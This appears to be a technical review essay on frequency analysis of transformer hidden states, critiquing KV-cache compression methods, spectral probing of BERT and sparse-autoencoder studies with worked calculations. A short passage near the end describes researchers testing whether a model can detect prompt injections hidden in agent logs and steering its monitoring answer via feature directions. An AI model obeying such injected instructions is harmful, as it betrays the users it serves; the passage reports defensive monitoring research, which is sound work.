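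Papers on models that process images also use similar names for different quantities. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how abruptly attention changes between neighbouring parts of an image and calls this "high-frequency energy". For questions that a model had answered wrongly, reading its answer from the layer with the least of this energy gave the correct answer in 43% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer that attended most to the image. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) computes a "high-frequency energy ratio" from attention weights and value matrices, while Noël uses the same term for a measure of hidden states on a graph.

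## Whether the strongest frequency bands are the important ones

The amount of energy in a frequency band doesn't alone establish whether a transformer needs that band, because a network may ignore a large part of a signal or depend on a small one. Several methods save computation or memory by discarding the high-frequency part of the hidden states or key-value cache, because most of the energy lies at low frequencies, and the compressed models often perform well. Kai and colleagues infer from their spectra that low frequencies "capture most of the essential information" and that the model can do without the rest. *TACT-KV* (2026), a newer compression method for medical image models, repeats this rationale.

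### What energy guarantees

If the discarded bins hold 5% of a signal's energy, the squared error of the reconstruction is 5% of the original energy, by Parseval's theorem. Keeping the strongest bins therefore gives the smallest squared error for a given number of bins, but not necessarily the smallest change in the model's output.

Bin 0 of the keys is an extreme case. Subtracting the average key $m$ from every key changes all of a token's attention scores by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In a model such as GPT-2, which doesn't rotate its keys, the attention weights stay exactly the same, even if bin 0 held 90% of the keys' energy. (In LLaMA-2, rotation makes the contribution of $m$ depend on the distance between tokens, so removing it does change the weights.)

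Training can also create a mismatch between how much energy a feature has and how much the network uses it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss a small network that learned to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one only about 5%. Training the complicated feature first narrowed the gap, so the difference partly reflects the order of learning. This experiment measured variance along directions among the network's units rather than along frequencies, but keeping only the strongest directions would have missed the complicated feature, one of the two the network computed.

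### Shortening the sequence

The Fourier Transformer, designed by He and colleagues, exploits the spectra they had measured in RoBERTa. Between two layers, it applies a cosine transform to each channel, removes the highest-frequency bins, and inverts the transform at the shorter length. Keeping 20% of the bins turns 1,000 hidden states into 200, so all later layers have less to compute.

The four-token channels show what this does. Keeping the lowest two of four bins turns (3, 3, 1, 1) into (2.92, 1.08), which preserves the step, and (3, 1, 3, 1) into (2.38, 1.62), which loses the alternation. (These figures include a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}$ that restores the original scale, a correction that Kai and colleagues use in their own method.)

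He and colleagues trained the model from scratch on the Long Range Arena, whose inputs run from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and cut the sequence by 80% at the first layer. Average accuracy was 67.54%, compared with 54.39% for a plain transformer, and the model ran 17.7 times as fast on 4,000-token texts. It beat all earlier transformer models on every task except ListOps, which involves computing the value of a nested mathematical expression. It scored 40.73% on that task, compared with 46.85% for a model with sparse attention. He and colleagues suggest that single tokens matter more in such expressions.

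The 13-point gain is weak evidence that energy indicates importance. The model never learned to use the high frequencies, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary transformer relies on them. The cut also comes at the first layer, whereas in RoBERTa the energy concentrates only in later layers. The Long Range Arena inputs include single bytes and pixels, whose spectra may differ from those of word embeddings, but concentration that develops with depth can't explain the success of such an early cut. Shortening a sequence may itself make the task easier to learn. The comparison scores come from earlier papers, so differences in training may also contribute to the gain.

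In BART, a pretrained model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it, He and colleagues removed frequency bins after the encoder's second layer and then fine-tuned the model. With half the bins removed, it scored 44.65 on summarizing news articles, slightly above the original BART's 44.16. With 70% removed, it scored 26.2 on long-form question answering, compared with 26.8 for the original, and some further pretraining raised its score to 26.9. When they varied the share of bins removed on the question-answering task, fine-tuning each time, performance dropped little until fewer than 30% of the bins remained.

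Some high frequencies can still reach BART's decoder, however. The decoder needs fine positional detail, so He and colleagues stretch the shortened sequence back to its original length and add the outputs of all the encoder's blocks. The first block's output comes from before the sequence is shortened, so it can carry fast variation that can't pass through the encoder's upper ten layers.

He and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing bins, including removing those with the lowest average amplitude. Cutting off the high frequencies worked best, though they give no scores. This result counts against simply keeping the bins with the most energy, since removing the weakest bins worked less well.

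### Compressing the key-value cache

FreqKV, by Kai and colleagues, compresses the stored keys and values of a model that generates text from left to right. In LLaMA-2, when the 4,096-token cache is full, FreqKV leaves the first four tokens intact, because they often act as attention sinks, and applies a cosine transform to the other 4,092. It keeps the lowest 2,046 frequency bins and inverts the transform to get 2,046 new cache entries. New tokens fill the freed space, and the process repeats when the cache is full again. FreqKV compresses the keys before applying rotary position encoding and numbers the entries by their place in the cache, so positions stay within the model's original limit.

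Old text is compressed many times, so it loses more detail than recent text. The first 4,092 tokens share 2,046 entries after one compression, 1,023 after two and about four after ten.

Kai and colleagues retrained LLaMA-2-7B for 1,000 steps, mostly through small low-rank additions to its weights. On books, they compared its perplexity with that of a fully fine-tuned model that keeps its whole cache:

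| Context length | Whole cache | FreqKV |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 7.55 | 7.45 |
| 4,096 | 7.21 | 7.12 |
| 8,192 | 6.98 | 7.04 |
| 32,768 | – | 7.02 |

FreqKV's lead at the two shorter lengths must come from training, since nothing has been compressed yet. Doubling the context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowers perplexity by 0.23 with the full cache but by only 0.08 with FreqKV, so the compressed half of the context provides about a third of the usual benefit. On mathematical papers at 32,768 tokens, FreqKV's perplexity was 2.72, against 2.50 for a model with a full cache. Kai and colleagues explain that a single symbol can change the meaning of a formula and that compression preserves such detail poorly.

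Perplexity stays at 7.73 up to 256,000 tokens on a separate set of books, but recent text alone can keep perplexity low, so this doesn't show that the model still uses the beginning of the book. On a harder test, finding specific items in a long text, LLaMA-3-8B with FreqKV scored 97.44 at 8,000 tokens, which fit in its original window, and 25.47 at 16,000, which exceed it. Over the same range, its score rose from 84.67 to 87.33 for identifying the most frequent words but fell from 91.80 to 45.10 on a similar word-counting task.

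The low bins preserve some useful information about old text. Kai and colleagues trained a version that kept only the most recent tokens, and it was worse than FreqKV at retrieval. The rival compression methods scored close to zero at 16,000 tokens, but Kai and colleagues attribute this to positions outside the models' range, so it isn't evidence about frequencies.

### Low bins against high bins

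Kai and colleagues tested the two halves of the spectrum directly on summaries of government reports, meetings and news. The table adds their results for the whole cache and for the lowest 1% of bins:

| What the cache keeps | GovReport | QMSum | MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (original model) | 27.3 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| Lowest 50% of bins | 25.51 | 21.81 | 26.9 |
| Highest 50% of bins | 14.21 | 16.54 | 15.55 |
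| Lowest 1% of bins | 15.96 | 17.39 | 15.91 |

The low-frequency half is clearly better than the high-frequency half for this purpose. It also beats the whole cache on two datasets, but FreqKV had extra training on long documents that the original model did not have.

The last row fits poorly with the idea that energy measures importance. The lowest 1% of bins includes the constant component and the slowest waves, so it probably holds more energy than the entire high-frequency half, yet it scores only slightly better. Both scores may be close to what the model can achieve from the uncompressed tokens alone.

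The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the slow waves from that of the constant component (bin 0), since discarding the low half removes both. The values then lose their average vector, which later layers were trained to receive, and the compressed keys no longer share an offset with the uncompressed ones. A fairer test would keep bin 0 in both versions.

Perplexity on books has the same problem. At 8,192 tokens it was 7.74 with the low-frequency half and 8.42 with the high-frequency half. The high-frequency version scored 8.29 on a context of only 2,048 tokens, which needs no compression, so its compressed cache seems to be worse than having no older text at all. This suggests that the altered cache disrupts the model rather than merely containing little information.

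Kai and colleagues relate their result to the "Frequency Principle", the idea that neural networks learn low frequencies first. But frequency in that principle means how fast a network's output changes as its input changes, not how fast hidden states vary from token to token.

### The synonym test

To find out what the bands encode, Kai and colleagues replaced 1% of the words in 100 news articles with synonyms. They then used cosine similarity to measure how much the keys and values changed in the low and high halves of the spectrum. The low half changed less, and they conclude that low frequencies encode global information and high frequencies encode local detail.

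The result would be much the same if the bands had no such meanings. A change at one token is a spike, whose energy spreads over all the bins. Each half of the spectrum therefore receives a disturbance of about the same size, but the low half has more energy to begin with. If a band has energy $E$ and the disturbance has energy $D$ and is perpendicular to the original signal, the cosine similarity is

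$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + D/E}}$$

If the low band has an energy of 9, the high band has an energy of 1, and each has a disturbance of 0.1, the similarities are 0.994 for the low band and 0.953 for the high band. Swapping the energies would swap the similarities, whatever information the bands contained.

Differences in token count could add to the difference. If a synonym has one more token than the word it replaces, every later token moves by one place. A wave with a period of $p$ tokens that moves by one place has a similarity of $\cos(2\pi/p)$ with the original. This is 0.998 for a period of 100 tokens, 0 for a period of four and −1 for a period of two. A test of this kind therefore needs synonyms with the same number of tokens as the words they replace.

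Attention also spreads the effect of a synonym to other tokens, so the real disturbance isn't a pure spike. One could measure the disturbance's absolute energy in each band and compare it with the effect of adding random vectors of the same size at the same tokens. If low frequencies do encode global meaning, changing the subject of the whole article should alter the low band more than expected from that band's share of the energy.

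### Removing one band at a time

Li, Fu and colleagues designed FAEDKV to keep the frequency bands that most affect perplexity in each layer. To find these bands, they ran 100 Wikipedia texts through a model without retraining it. One layer at a time, they took the Fourier transform of the keys and values, divided the bins into contiguous bands, set one band to zero, inverted the transform, and measured the relative rise in perplexity. Low bands often mattered more, but many high bands mattered as well, so they advise against a simple low-pass filter.

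On the LongBench collection of long-text tasks, Llama-3-8B averaged 33.42 with its full cache. With FAEDKV, it averaged 33.24 using 25% of the cache and 25.21 using 9.4%. At the smaller size, the best rival method scored 19.91. But the rivals discard whole tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether the high bands contribute to FAEDKV's gain. A version of FAEDKV that kept the same number of bins but chose the lowest ones would have tested this.

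The ablation may also mislabel some frequency bands. Li, Fu and colleagues number the Fourier bins from 0 to $N-1$ and divide the whole range into bands. Because the upper half mirrors the lower half, the last band contains the slowest waves again. If they counted bands near $N-1$ as high-frequency, some of their evidence for the importance of high frequencies actually concerns low ones.

Setting only one of two mirror bins to zero doesn't remove the wave. If the program keeps only the real part of the result, the wave retains half its amplitude and a quarter of its energy. A better ablation would remove mirror bins in pairs and order the bands by actual frequency.

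### Tokens that depart from the smoothed cache

*Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* uses a low-pass filter for almost the opposite purpose from FreqKV. Its method, FlashCache, smooths the keys and values of a model that processes images and text, but uses the smoothed versions only to rank tokens by how far their original keys and values lie from the smoothed ones. It keeps the tokens that deviate most, with all their frequencies, and discards the rest.

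In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the tokens with the largest deviations reduced performance faster than removing random ones, while removing those with the smallest deviations reduced it less. With 20% of the cache, FlashCache scored 26.72 on finding specific items in long inputs, close to the full cache's 27.35. The best of five competing methods scored 13.59. Keeping only the first and most recent tokens scored 9.69, so attention sinks can't explain the result by themselves. On the paper's other tasks for this model, most methods had much closer scores.

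FlashCache worked best when the smoothed cache contained only the lowest 10–20% of the frequency bins. On a version of the retrieval task with images, it scored 29.69 with a cut-off at 20% and 20.08 at 90%. The useful deviations therefore extend below the highest frequencies.

These results are compatible with FreqKV's. Many neighbouring tokens share the slow variation, so losing one token does little harm even if the slow variation as a whole is essential. But a token that differs sharply from its neighbours may be the only one that holds a particular fact. FreqKV blurs such tokens, which could explain why its retrieval scores fall so far on longer texts.

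Li, Liu and colleagues found low frequencies more useful than high ones for another task. Their system, CacheTune, joins the caches of documents that a model has processed separately, then recomputes a few tokens whose keys and values lack the context of the earlier documents. To choose them, it reconstructs each token from the lowest half of the frequencies and takes the 15% with the largest reconstructed vectors. On two datasets, this selection included 90% and 86% of the tokens that would change most in the full context. Selecting by high-frequency size included 38% and 25%, and random selection included about 15%.

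Ranking tokens by the original, unfiltered vectors led to worse answers than ranking them after low-pass filtering, so the filter helps. But CacheTune and FlashCache rank tokens for different purposes, and a token that needs updating isn't necessarily one the model needs to keep. Neither experiment ranks the frequency bands themselves.

### Energy, usefulness and recoverability

A band's energy is different from its usefulness and its recoverability. Usefulness is how much the existing model's performance depends on the band, and measuring it requires altering the band without retraining the model, as in FAEDKV. Recoverability is how well a model can perform once it has been trained to work without the band, as in FreqKV and the Fourier Transformer.

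FreqKV's results give a rough estimate of how much training matters. A model trained to keep 75% of the bins had a perplexity of 7.75. Keeping only 25% without further training raised this to 7.97, but a model trained with 25% from the start reached 7.84. Training at 25% therefore avoids about 60% of the increase. A test that always retrains the model would miss this part of the original model's dependence on the discarded bins.

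An image model can learn a lot from a frequency band that holds little energy. Most of the energy in natural images lies at low frequencies, but in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a model that identified about 50% of ImageNet images correctly from high frequencies that are nearly invisible to people. Another model identified over 30% correctly from low frequencies, after filtering had reduced the images to blobs of colour. The two filters weren't equally severe, so the scores don't show which band is more useful, but both bands clearly contain usable information.

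Information that can be extracted from a model may still have little effect on its answers. *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) found that models store image content in parts of the cache that they hardly use for the task. It argues against choosing which parts to keep by how well the image can be reconstructed from them. Attention also predicted actual use only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.11.

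### An ablation matched for energy

Deleting a band with energy 9 removes nine times as much energy as deleting one with energy 1. If the first deletion does more damage, the cause may be the size of the change or the kind of information lost. Someone designing a compressed cache doesn't need to separate the two, because they only need to know what happens when the band is gone. But testing whether the model is more sensitive to one frequency than to another requires changes of equal size.

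Yin and colleagues tested image models by adding noise of a fixed size at each frequency in turn. A model trained in the ordinary way was highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random noise made the model more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones, so sensitivity depends on both training and frequency. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes related tests in which researchers removed single frequency components from images or kept only one band.

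The same approach would work for the key-value cache. To weaken two bands equally, one should match the energy of the difference between the original and altered signals. Shrinking every wave in a band of energy $E$ by a fraction $f$ produces a difference with energy $f^2E$. If the low band has energy 9 and the high band has energy 1, shrinking the low waves by one sixth and the high waves by one half gives a difference with energy 0.25 in each band. Removing equal amounts of energy would not be a fair match, because taking 0.5 units from each band gives a difference with energy 0.007 in the low band and 0.086 in the high band.

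The experiment would treat bin 0 separately, alter mirror bins together, and repeat the test with added noise, which works even on bands with little energy. It would need tasks that depend on exact details, such as retrieving a number, as well as summaries. Measuring the loss before any retraining would show how useful each band is per unit of change. Deleting whole bands and retraining each version for the same number of steps would then show how well the model can recover, with a model that has no access to the old text as the baseline.

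## Whether frequency bands separate kinds of linguistic information

Part of speech can change with every word, while the topic often stays the same for pages. If BERT stores each in signals that vary at a matching speed, a filter should separate them. Tamkin and colleagues used such filters and found that part of speech was easiest to read from fast variation and topic from slow variation. Later work found a similar division in six languages. However, much of this match would appear for any labels that change at those speeds, regardless of their meaning.

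### Five bands of BERT

Tamkin and colleagues ran texts through BERT-Base without changing its weights. They applied the cosine transform to each channel, kept one band of frequency bins and inverted the transform, which gave every token a filtered vector of the usual length. The table lists the bands, with the corrected periods for a 512-token input:

| Band | Bins | Period in tokens | Share of all bins | Intended scale |
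|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or constant | 0.4% | Document |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | 1.4% | Paragraph |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | 4.9% | Sentence |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | 18.8% | Clause |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | 74.6% | Word |

They then trained a probe on each band. A probe is a small classifier used to test what information hidden states contain. These probes were linear, meaning that each label's score was a learned weighted sum of the channels. They classified one token at a time, even when the label belonged to a whole document.

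The three tasks were to name each word's part of speech, to name the dialogue act of an utterance in a phone conversation, such as an apology or a hedge, and to tell which of 20 online newsgroups a post came from. The high band worked best for part of speech, the mid band for dialogue acts and the low band for topic.

Two results complicate this picture. The high band did worse than the full vector on part-of-speech tagging, so slower variation also helps with that task. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that it helps where neighbouring words share a tag, as in a list of nouns. The low band did much better than the full vector on topic classification. They suggest that the fast variation in the full vector interferes with the probe.

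### Learned filters and other languages

In *Spectral Probing*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) repeated the word and document tasks with slightly different data. They also trained a filter along with the probe. It has 512 weights between 0 and 1, one per bin, so it can keep any mixture of frequencies instead of a single band. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Input to the probe | Part of speech | Topic |
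|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 95.8 | 41.3 |
| Low band | 21.9 | 71.2 |
| Mid-low band | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| Mid band | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| Mid-high band | 48.6 | 5.6 |
| High band | 90.6 | 5.6 |
| Learned filter | 95.9 | 72.1 |

The filter learned for topic kept only the lowest frequencies, while the one learned for part of speech favoured high frequencies but kept a surprising amount of the rest.

They then trained filters for seven tasks on a multilingual version of BERT, in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The average accuracies were:

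| Task | What each label covers | Full vector | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | A word | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Grammatical relation | A word | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Names of people, places and organizations | A word | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Whether an answer is correct | The whole text | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment of a review | The whole text | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| Product category of a review | The whole text | 27.1 | 37.2 |
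| Whether one sentence follows from another | The whole text | 44.1 | 56.3 |

Filtering helped little when the label covered a word and a lot when it covered the whole text. The filters for a given task were nearly the same in every language, with an overlap of 94% to 98%.

The filters for sentiment and product category overlapped almost perfectly. These are different kinds of information, since a review of either a lamp or a book can be positive or negative. But both labels stay the same from the first token of a review to the last.

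### The time scale of the labels

Averaging token vectors helps a linear probe predict a label that applies to a whole text, regardless of what the label means. Suppose the probe chooses between two topics, and let the margin be the right topic's score minus the wrong topic's score. Two tokens in a football article have margins of 3 and −1, so the probe gets the first right and the second wrong. Averaging their vectors gives both tokens a margin of 1, so the probe gets both right.

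The loss that training minimizes, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, falls from an average of 0.68 to 0.31. This isn't special to the numbers chosen. The loss curve bends upward everywhere, so for margins $m_1, \dots, m_N$ with average $\bar{m}$,

$$\ln(1+e^{-\bar{m}}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln(1+e^{-m_t})$$

and the same holds with more than two labels. Replacing every token's vector with the average over the text can therefore never raise a linear probe's training loss on a label that covers that text. A filter trained on such labels has a reason to keep bin 0 and discard everything else, whether the labels are topics, sentiments or something arbitrary.

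The inequality also explains why the faster bands failed. Any band without bin 0 averages to zero over the text. In the example, subtracting the average leaves margins of 2 and −2, with an average loss of 1.13. A probe that ignores the hidden states and treats both topics as equally likely has a lower loss, 0.69. Training on such a band can do no better than ignoring the hidden states, so accuracy stays near chance, which is about 5% for 20 newsgroups. The three bands at 5.6% fit this prediction, but they give no evidence about whether fast variation contains topic information, because this probe couldn't have used it.

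The mid-low band also lacks bin 0, yet it scored 18.4%, probably because many posts are shorter than 512 tokens. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues shrink their learned filter to fit a shorter text by averaging neighbouring weights. If they shrink the fixed bands in the same way, bin 0 of a 128-token post gets the average of the first four weights, two of which belong to the mid-low band, so half of the constant component passes through.

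This would also explain why the low and mid-low bands score almost the same on part of speech, which the researchers tested on single sentences. In a 32-token sentence, both bands would contain only the constant component, so every word would have the same vector and the probe would have to give every word the same tag. Neither band could then score higher than the share of words with the most common tag in each sentence, however well BERT represents grammar.

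### The width of the bands

The high band has a further advantage on part of speech, because it contains three quarters of all the bins. Suppose the tokens' values in a channel are unrelated to one another, with an average energy of 1 each. A filter that keeps a share $p$ of the bins multiplies each token's own value by about $p$ and adds interference from the other tokens. The energy of what remains of the token's own value is $p^2$, and the energy of the interference is $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is

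$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ratio is about 3 for the high band, 0.23 for the mid-high band and 0.05 for the mid band. Part-of-speech accuracy falls in the same order. The formula doesn't depend on frequency, so for information of this kind, a filter that kept the lowest 382 bins would work as well as one that kept the highest 382. Comparing those two filters would show whether part-of-speech accuracy depends on fast variation or only on having enough bins.

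### The prism layer

Tamkin and colleagues also tried to make BERT separate the scales itself. Their prism layer divides the 768 channels into five groups and lets only one band through in each. They placed it after BERT's last layer and trained the whole model for 50,000 steps on BERT's usual task, predicting masked words. For comparison, they gave an unmodified BERT the same extra training. The accuracies were:

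| Model | Topic | Dialogue act | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.21 | 47.09 | 95.86 |
| BERT with a prism layer | 51.01 | 54.02 | 94.41 |
| Its low-band channels alone | 45.1 | – | 16.8 |
| Its high-band channels alone | 5.3 | – | 84.1 |
| A prism layer after every layer | 45.2 | 51.8 | 94.0 |

The prism layer raises topic accuracy by 18.8 points and lowers part-of-speech accuracy by 1.5. But it also gives the topic probe about 154 channels that are nearly averages over the document, while the probe on ordinary BERT works from single tokens. Those averages would improve the probe even if BERT had learned nothing new. In the *Spectral Probing* experiments, a low-pass filter raised topic accuracy by 30 points without retraining BERT, though the data split was different and the starting accuracy higher. The missing comparison is an ordinary BERT with the same five filters applied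 to the same five groups of channels after training.

Another experiment avoids this problem because it uses no labels. Tamkin and colleagues masked 100 consecutive tokens in the middle of each text, so that the models had to rely on distant context. The model with the prism layer gave the missing words clearly higher probabilities than ordinary BERT did. Its predictions just outside the gap got worse, while BERT's didn't, which suggests that the prism model depended more on the missing text. So a model can learn to predict words from slow channels when its design forces it to, but this experiment doesn't show whether ordinary BERT does the same.

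### Labels that would test the match

Meaningless labels that change across a text as quickly as the real ones can help separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of how quickly it changes. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper on control tasks, which are tests of this general kind, but they don't report any for their frequency bands.

For part of speech, the control could assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "treaty" always has tag 7 and "was" always has tag 31. These tags vary from word to word like real ones but have nothing to do with grammar. If accuracy on the random tags is also highest in the high band, that band's success with real tags isn't evidence that it carries syntax in particular. In each band, the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random ones would be more informative than accuracy on real tags alone.

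For topic, an artificial label could record whether a post has more commas than the typical post. I expect the low band would also predict this label best, since the label covers the whole post.

The opposite control would keep the topic labels but make them change more quickly across the text. One could label single words by subject, with "goalkeeper" as sport and "senator" as politics even when both occur in the same sentence. The low band should still do well if topic information as such belongs to low frequencies, but the high band should do better if the match comes from how quickly the labels change.

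Shuffling a document's hidden states before filtering can show whether their order matters. Any accuracy that survives in the low band comes from the average, which shuffling doesn't change. A probe can learn a topic from an average even when no channel represents the topic. For example, a channel might only detect football words, with a value of 1 at those words and 0 everywhere else. If a 400-token football article has 12 such words and a political article of the same length has 2, a probe that sees one token at a time can tell the articles apart with only 51% accuracy. After averaging, every token has the value 0.03 in the football article and 0.005 in the political one, which separates them perfectly.

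### Whether abstract features change more slowly

A stronger test of a slow topic signal requires texts in which the topic changes. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to name the current subject at every token. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of frequency bands. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for something recognizable.

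Their version gives each feature a running average over the tokens so far, and training sets how far back each average extends. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the 1% of features whose averages extend furthest back identified the subject with an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.56 for a random 1%. Training used no subject labels, so subject information does concentrate in those features.

Much of this result comes from the averaging, however. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which treats every token separately, scored 0.79 with all its features. A running average of the same features, with a memory of roughly ten tokens, scored 0.91. The persistent version scored only 0.83 with all its features. Luo and colleagues also examined the slow features before averaging, in one text made of four sentences on different subjects. The average similarity was 0.17 between tokens on the same subject and 0.14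 between tokens on different subjects, a difference of 0.03. After averaging, the difference was 0.57. Despite their name, the slow features have activations that jump more from token to token than those of an ordinary autoencoder.

The evidence for slow variation in the hidden states themselves is better. Luo and colleagues measured how long a hidden state stays shifted in a feature's direction after the feature activates. In ordinary documents, some of the shift remained 512 tokens later. In text made by joining sentences from unrelated documents, it disappeared much sooner. The persistence therefore depends on coherence across the document and not only on grammar within sentences. It could still come from repetition, because an article about cancer keeps using words about cancer, and each one can renew the shift.

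In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that meaning changes slowly and train one group of features to be similar at neighbouring tokens. This made the subject of an exam question easier to identify from those features. The result doesn't test the assumption, since the training builds it in, but one of their variations comes close to an artificial-label control. They also had a probe identify which question a token came from, a label that is constant over the text and otherwise arbitrary. When they trained the features to match a random earlier token instead of the previous one, accuracy on this label rose by 11 points, while accuracy on the subject fell by 2. Training for slower change therefore favoured information that stays constant within a text, which in this case was not the more abstract information.

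Two other measures of context are distinct from slowness, because a signal can be predictable and still change quickly. The sequence (3, 1, 3, 1), for example, is perfectly predictable from its past but changes as fast as possible. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of a hidden state. It also divides hidden states into a part that context predicts, which it describes as slow-moving, and a part that is new.

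Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how widely a feature's activation depends on earlier tokens. Features with a wider reach were harder to activate by inserting a few trigger words (correlations of −0.39 to −0.46) and somewhat more robust to paraphrase (correlation of 0.27), so reach is moderately associated with abstractness. But a feature with a wide reach can still change quickly from token to token. A feature that marks pronouns for someone named a page earlier would depend on a long context and still switch on and off within a sentence. Lin and colleagues also found that features with nearly identical descriptions could differ greatly in reach. For example, one feature for "beauty" might respond to the word itself and another to a whole scene.

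### Phrase and sentence rhythms

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, built texts with a known rhythm. Their English sentences each have four words, in two phrases of two words. In a long series of such sentences, a signal that tracks phrases repeats every two words, and a signal that tracks sentences repeats every four. They found units with peaks at these frequencies in the feed-forward layers of six language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

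Word types that recur at regular intervals can cause the same peaks. In a series of sentences like "old dogs chase cats", every second word is a noun. A unit that responds only to nouns gives the signal (0, 1, 0, 1), which has a peak at the phrase rate even though the unit does not encode phrases. The method comes from brain research, where the same dispute arose. Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, reproduced the published brain spectra with a model that used only information about single words. A later study, *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension*, argues the opposite but acknowledges that nouns and verbs recurred at fixed rates in the original experiment.

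An and colleagues therefore compared their texts with versions in which each sentence's words were shuffled. Shuffling removes both the phrases and the regular positions of the nouns, so either change could explain a difference between the two versions. Putting every sentence in the same wrong order, such as "dogs old cats chase", would break up the phrases but keep a noun in every second position.

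### Readable information and the model's use of it

As with the image content in little-used parts of the cache, a model may never use the information that a probe can read. Filtering makes the gap wider, because the vector that the probe reads is one that the model never had. After low-pass filtering, the first token of a newsgroup post contains information from the entire post. In a model that writes from left to right, it would include text that the model hadn't yet read when it processed that token. (The running averages of Luo and colleagues avoid this because they include only earlier tokens.)

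Testing whether a model uses this information requires changing its hidden states and observing what it does. Luo and colleagues tried this with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They gave Gemma-2-2B records of an agent's work and asked whether the records contained an injection. At the end of the suspicious passage, fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the clearest signal, but slow features kept it longer over the next 350 tokens. The researchers then shifted the hidden state at the end of the question by 10% of its length, toward what the probe classified as an injection. Shifting it along the slow features' direction moved the model's answer toward "yes" more than shifting it along the other directions.

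This shows that the model responds to the slow features' direction, which a probe can't show. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, since an artificial push can trigger a response that ordinary text never does. It also concerns the monitoring model's answer, not the agent's behaviour.

A closer test would weaken one band inside the model, matching the change for energy as in the cache experiment proposed above, and compare the effects on different kinds of prediction. If slow variation carries the topic and the model uses it, weakening the low band should hurt the prediction of subject words like "goalkeeper" more than that of grammatical words like "of". Weakening the high band should hurt the prediction of grammatical words more.

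## Whether frequency energy reveals a token's role

A stronger inference is that tokens with mostly low-frequency energy form the structure of a text, while those with mostly high-frequency energy supply detail. *FourierSampler* (He, Wang et al., 2026) draws this conclusion about diffusion language models and uses it to choose the order in which a model generates tokens.

A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked tokens. At each step it predicts a word for every masked position, keeps one or a few predictions and leaves the rest masked. Most decoding methods keep the predictions the model is most confident in, so the easy words are filled in first, wherever they are in the text.

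### The low-frequency ratio

He, Wang and colleagues take the last-layer hidden states of a text, apply a Fourier transform along each channel, keep the lower half of the frequency bins and invert the transform. If $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ and $l_t$ is its filtered version, the token's low-frequency ratio is

$$r_t = \frac{\|l_t\|^2}{\|h_t\|^2}$$

In a long text, the lower half holds the constant component and all waves with periods longer than about four tokens. The high-frequency ratio is $1 - r_t$.

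The first evidence comes from a short Python program that finds greatest common divisors and a short derivation of the formula for a difference of two squares. In the program, keywords such as "if", "elif" and "return" were among the 14 tokens with the highest low-frequency ratios, while function names and numbers were among the 14 with the highest high-frequency ratios. In the derivation, ordinary prose scored as low-frequency and formulas as high-frequency.

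The third piece of evidence is a count on WikiText-103, in which a token belongs to the low group if its ratio exceeds 0.5. Conjunctions, prepositions and adverbs fell into the low group most often, and verbs also tended toward it. Nouns tended most strongly toward the high group.

This count supports a correlation between the ratio and word class. Two other claims are independent of this correlation and of each other, namely that decoding low-frequency tokens first improves a model's answers and that the model itself encodes a token's role by frequency.

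### Energy at a single token

Over a whole sequence, the energies of the low and high bands add up to the total, by Parseval's theorem. At a single token they generally don't. If $g_t$ is the high-frequency part, then $h_t = l_t + g_t$ and

$$\|h_t\|^2 = \|l_t\|^2 + \|g_t\|^2 + 2\,l_t \cdot g_t$$

The cross terms $2\,l_t \cdot g_t$ cancel only when summed over all tokens. Take the channel (1, 0, 0, 0). With four tokens, the lower half of the bins contains only the average, so the low part is 0.25 everywhere and the high part is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25):

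| | Total energy | Low part | High part | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| Each other token | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | −0.125 |
| Whole sequence | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

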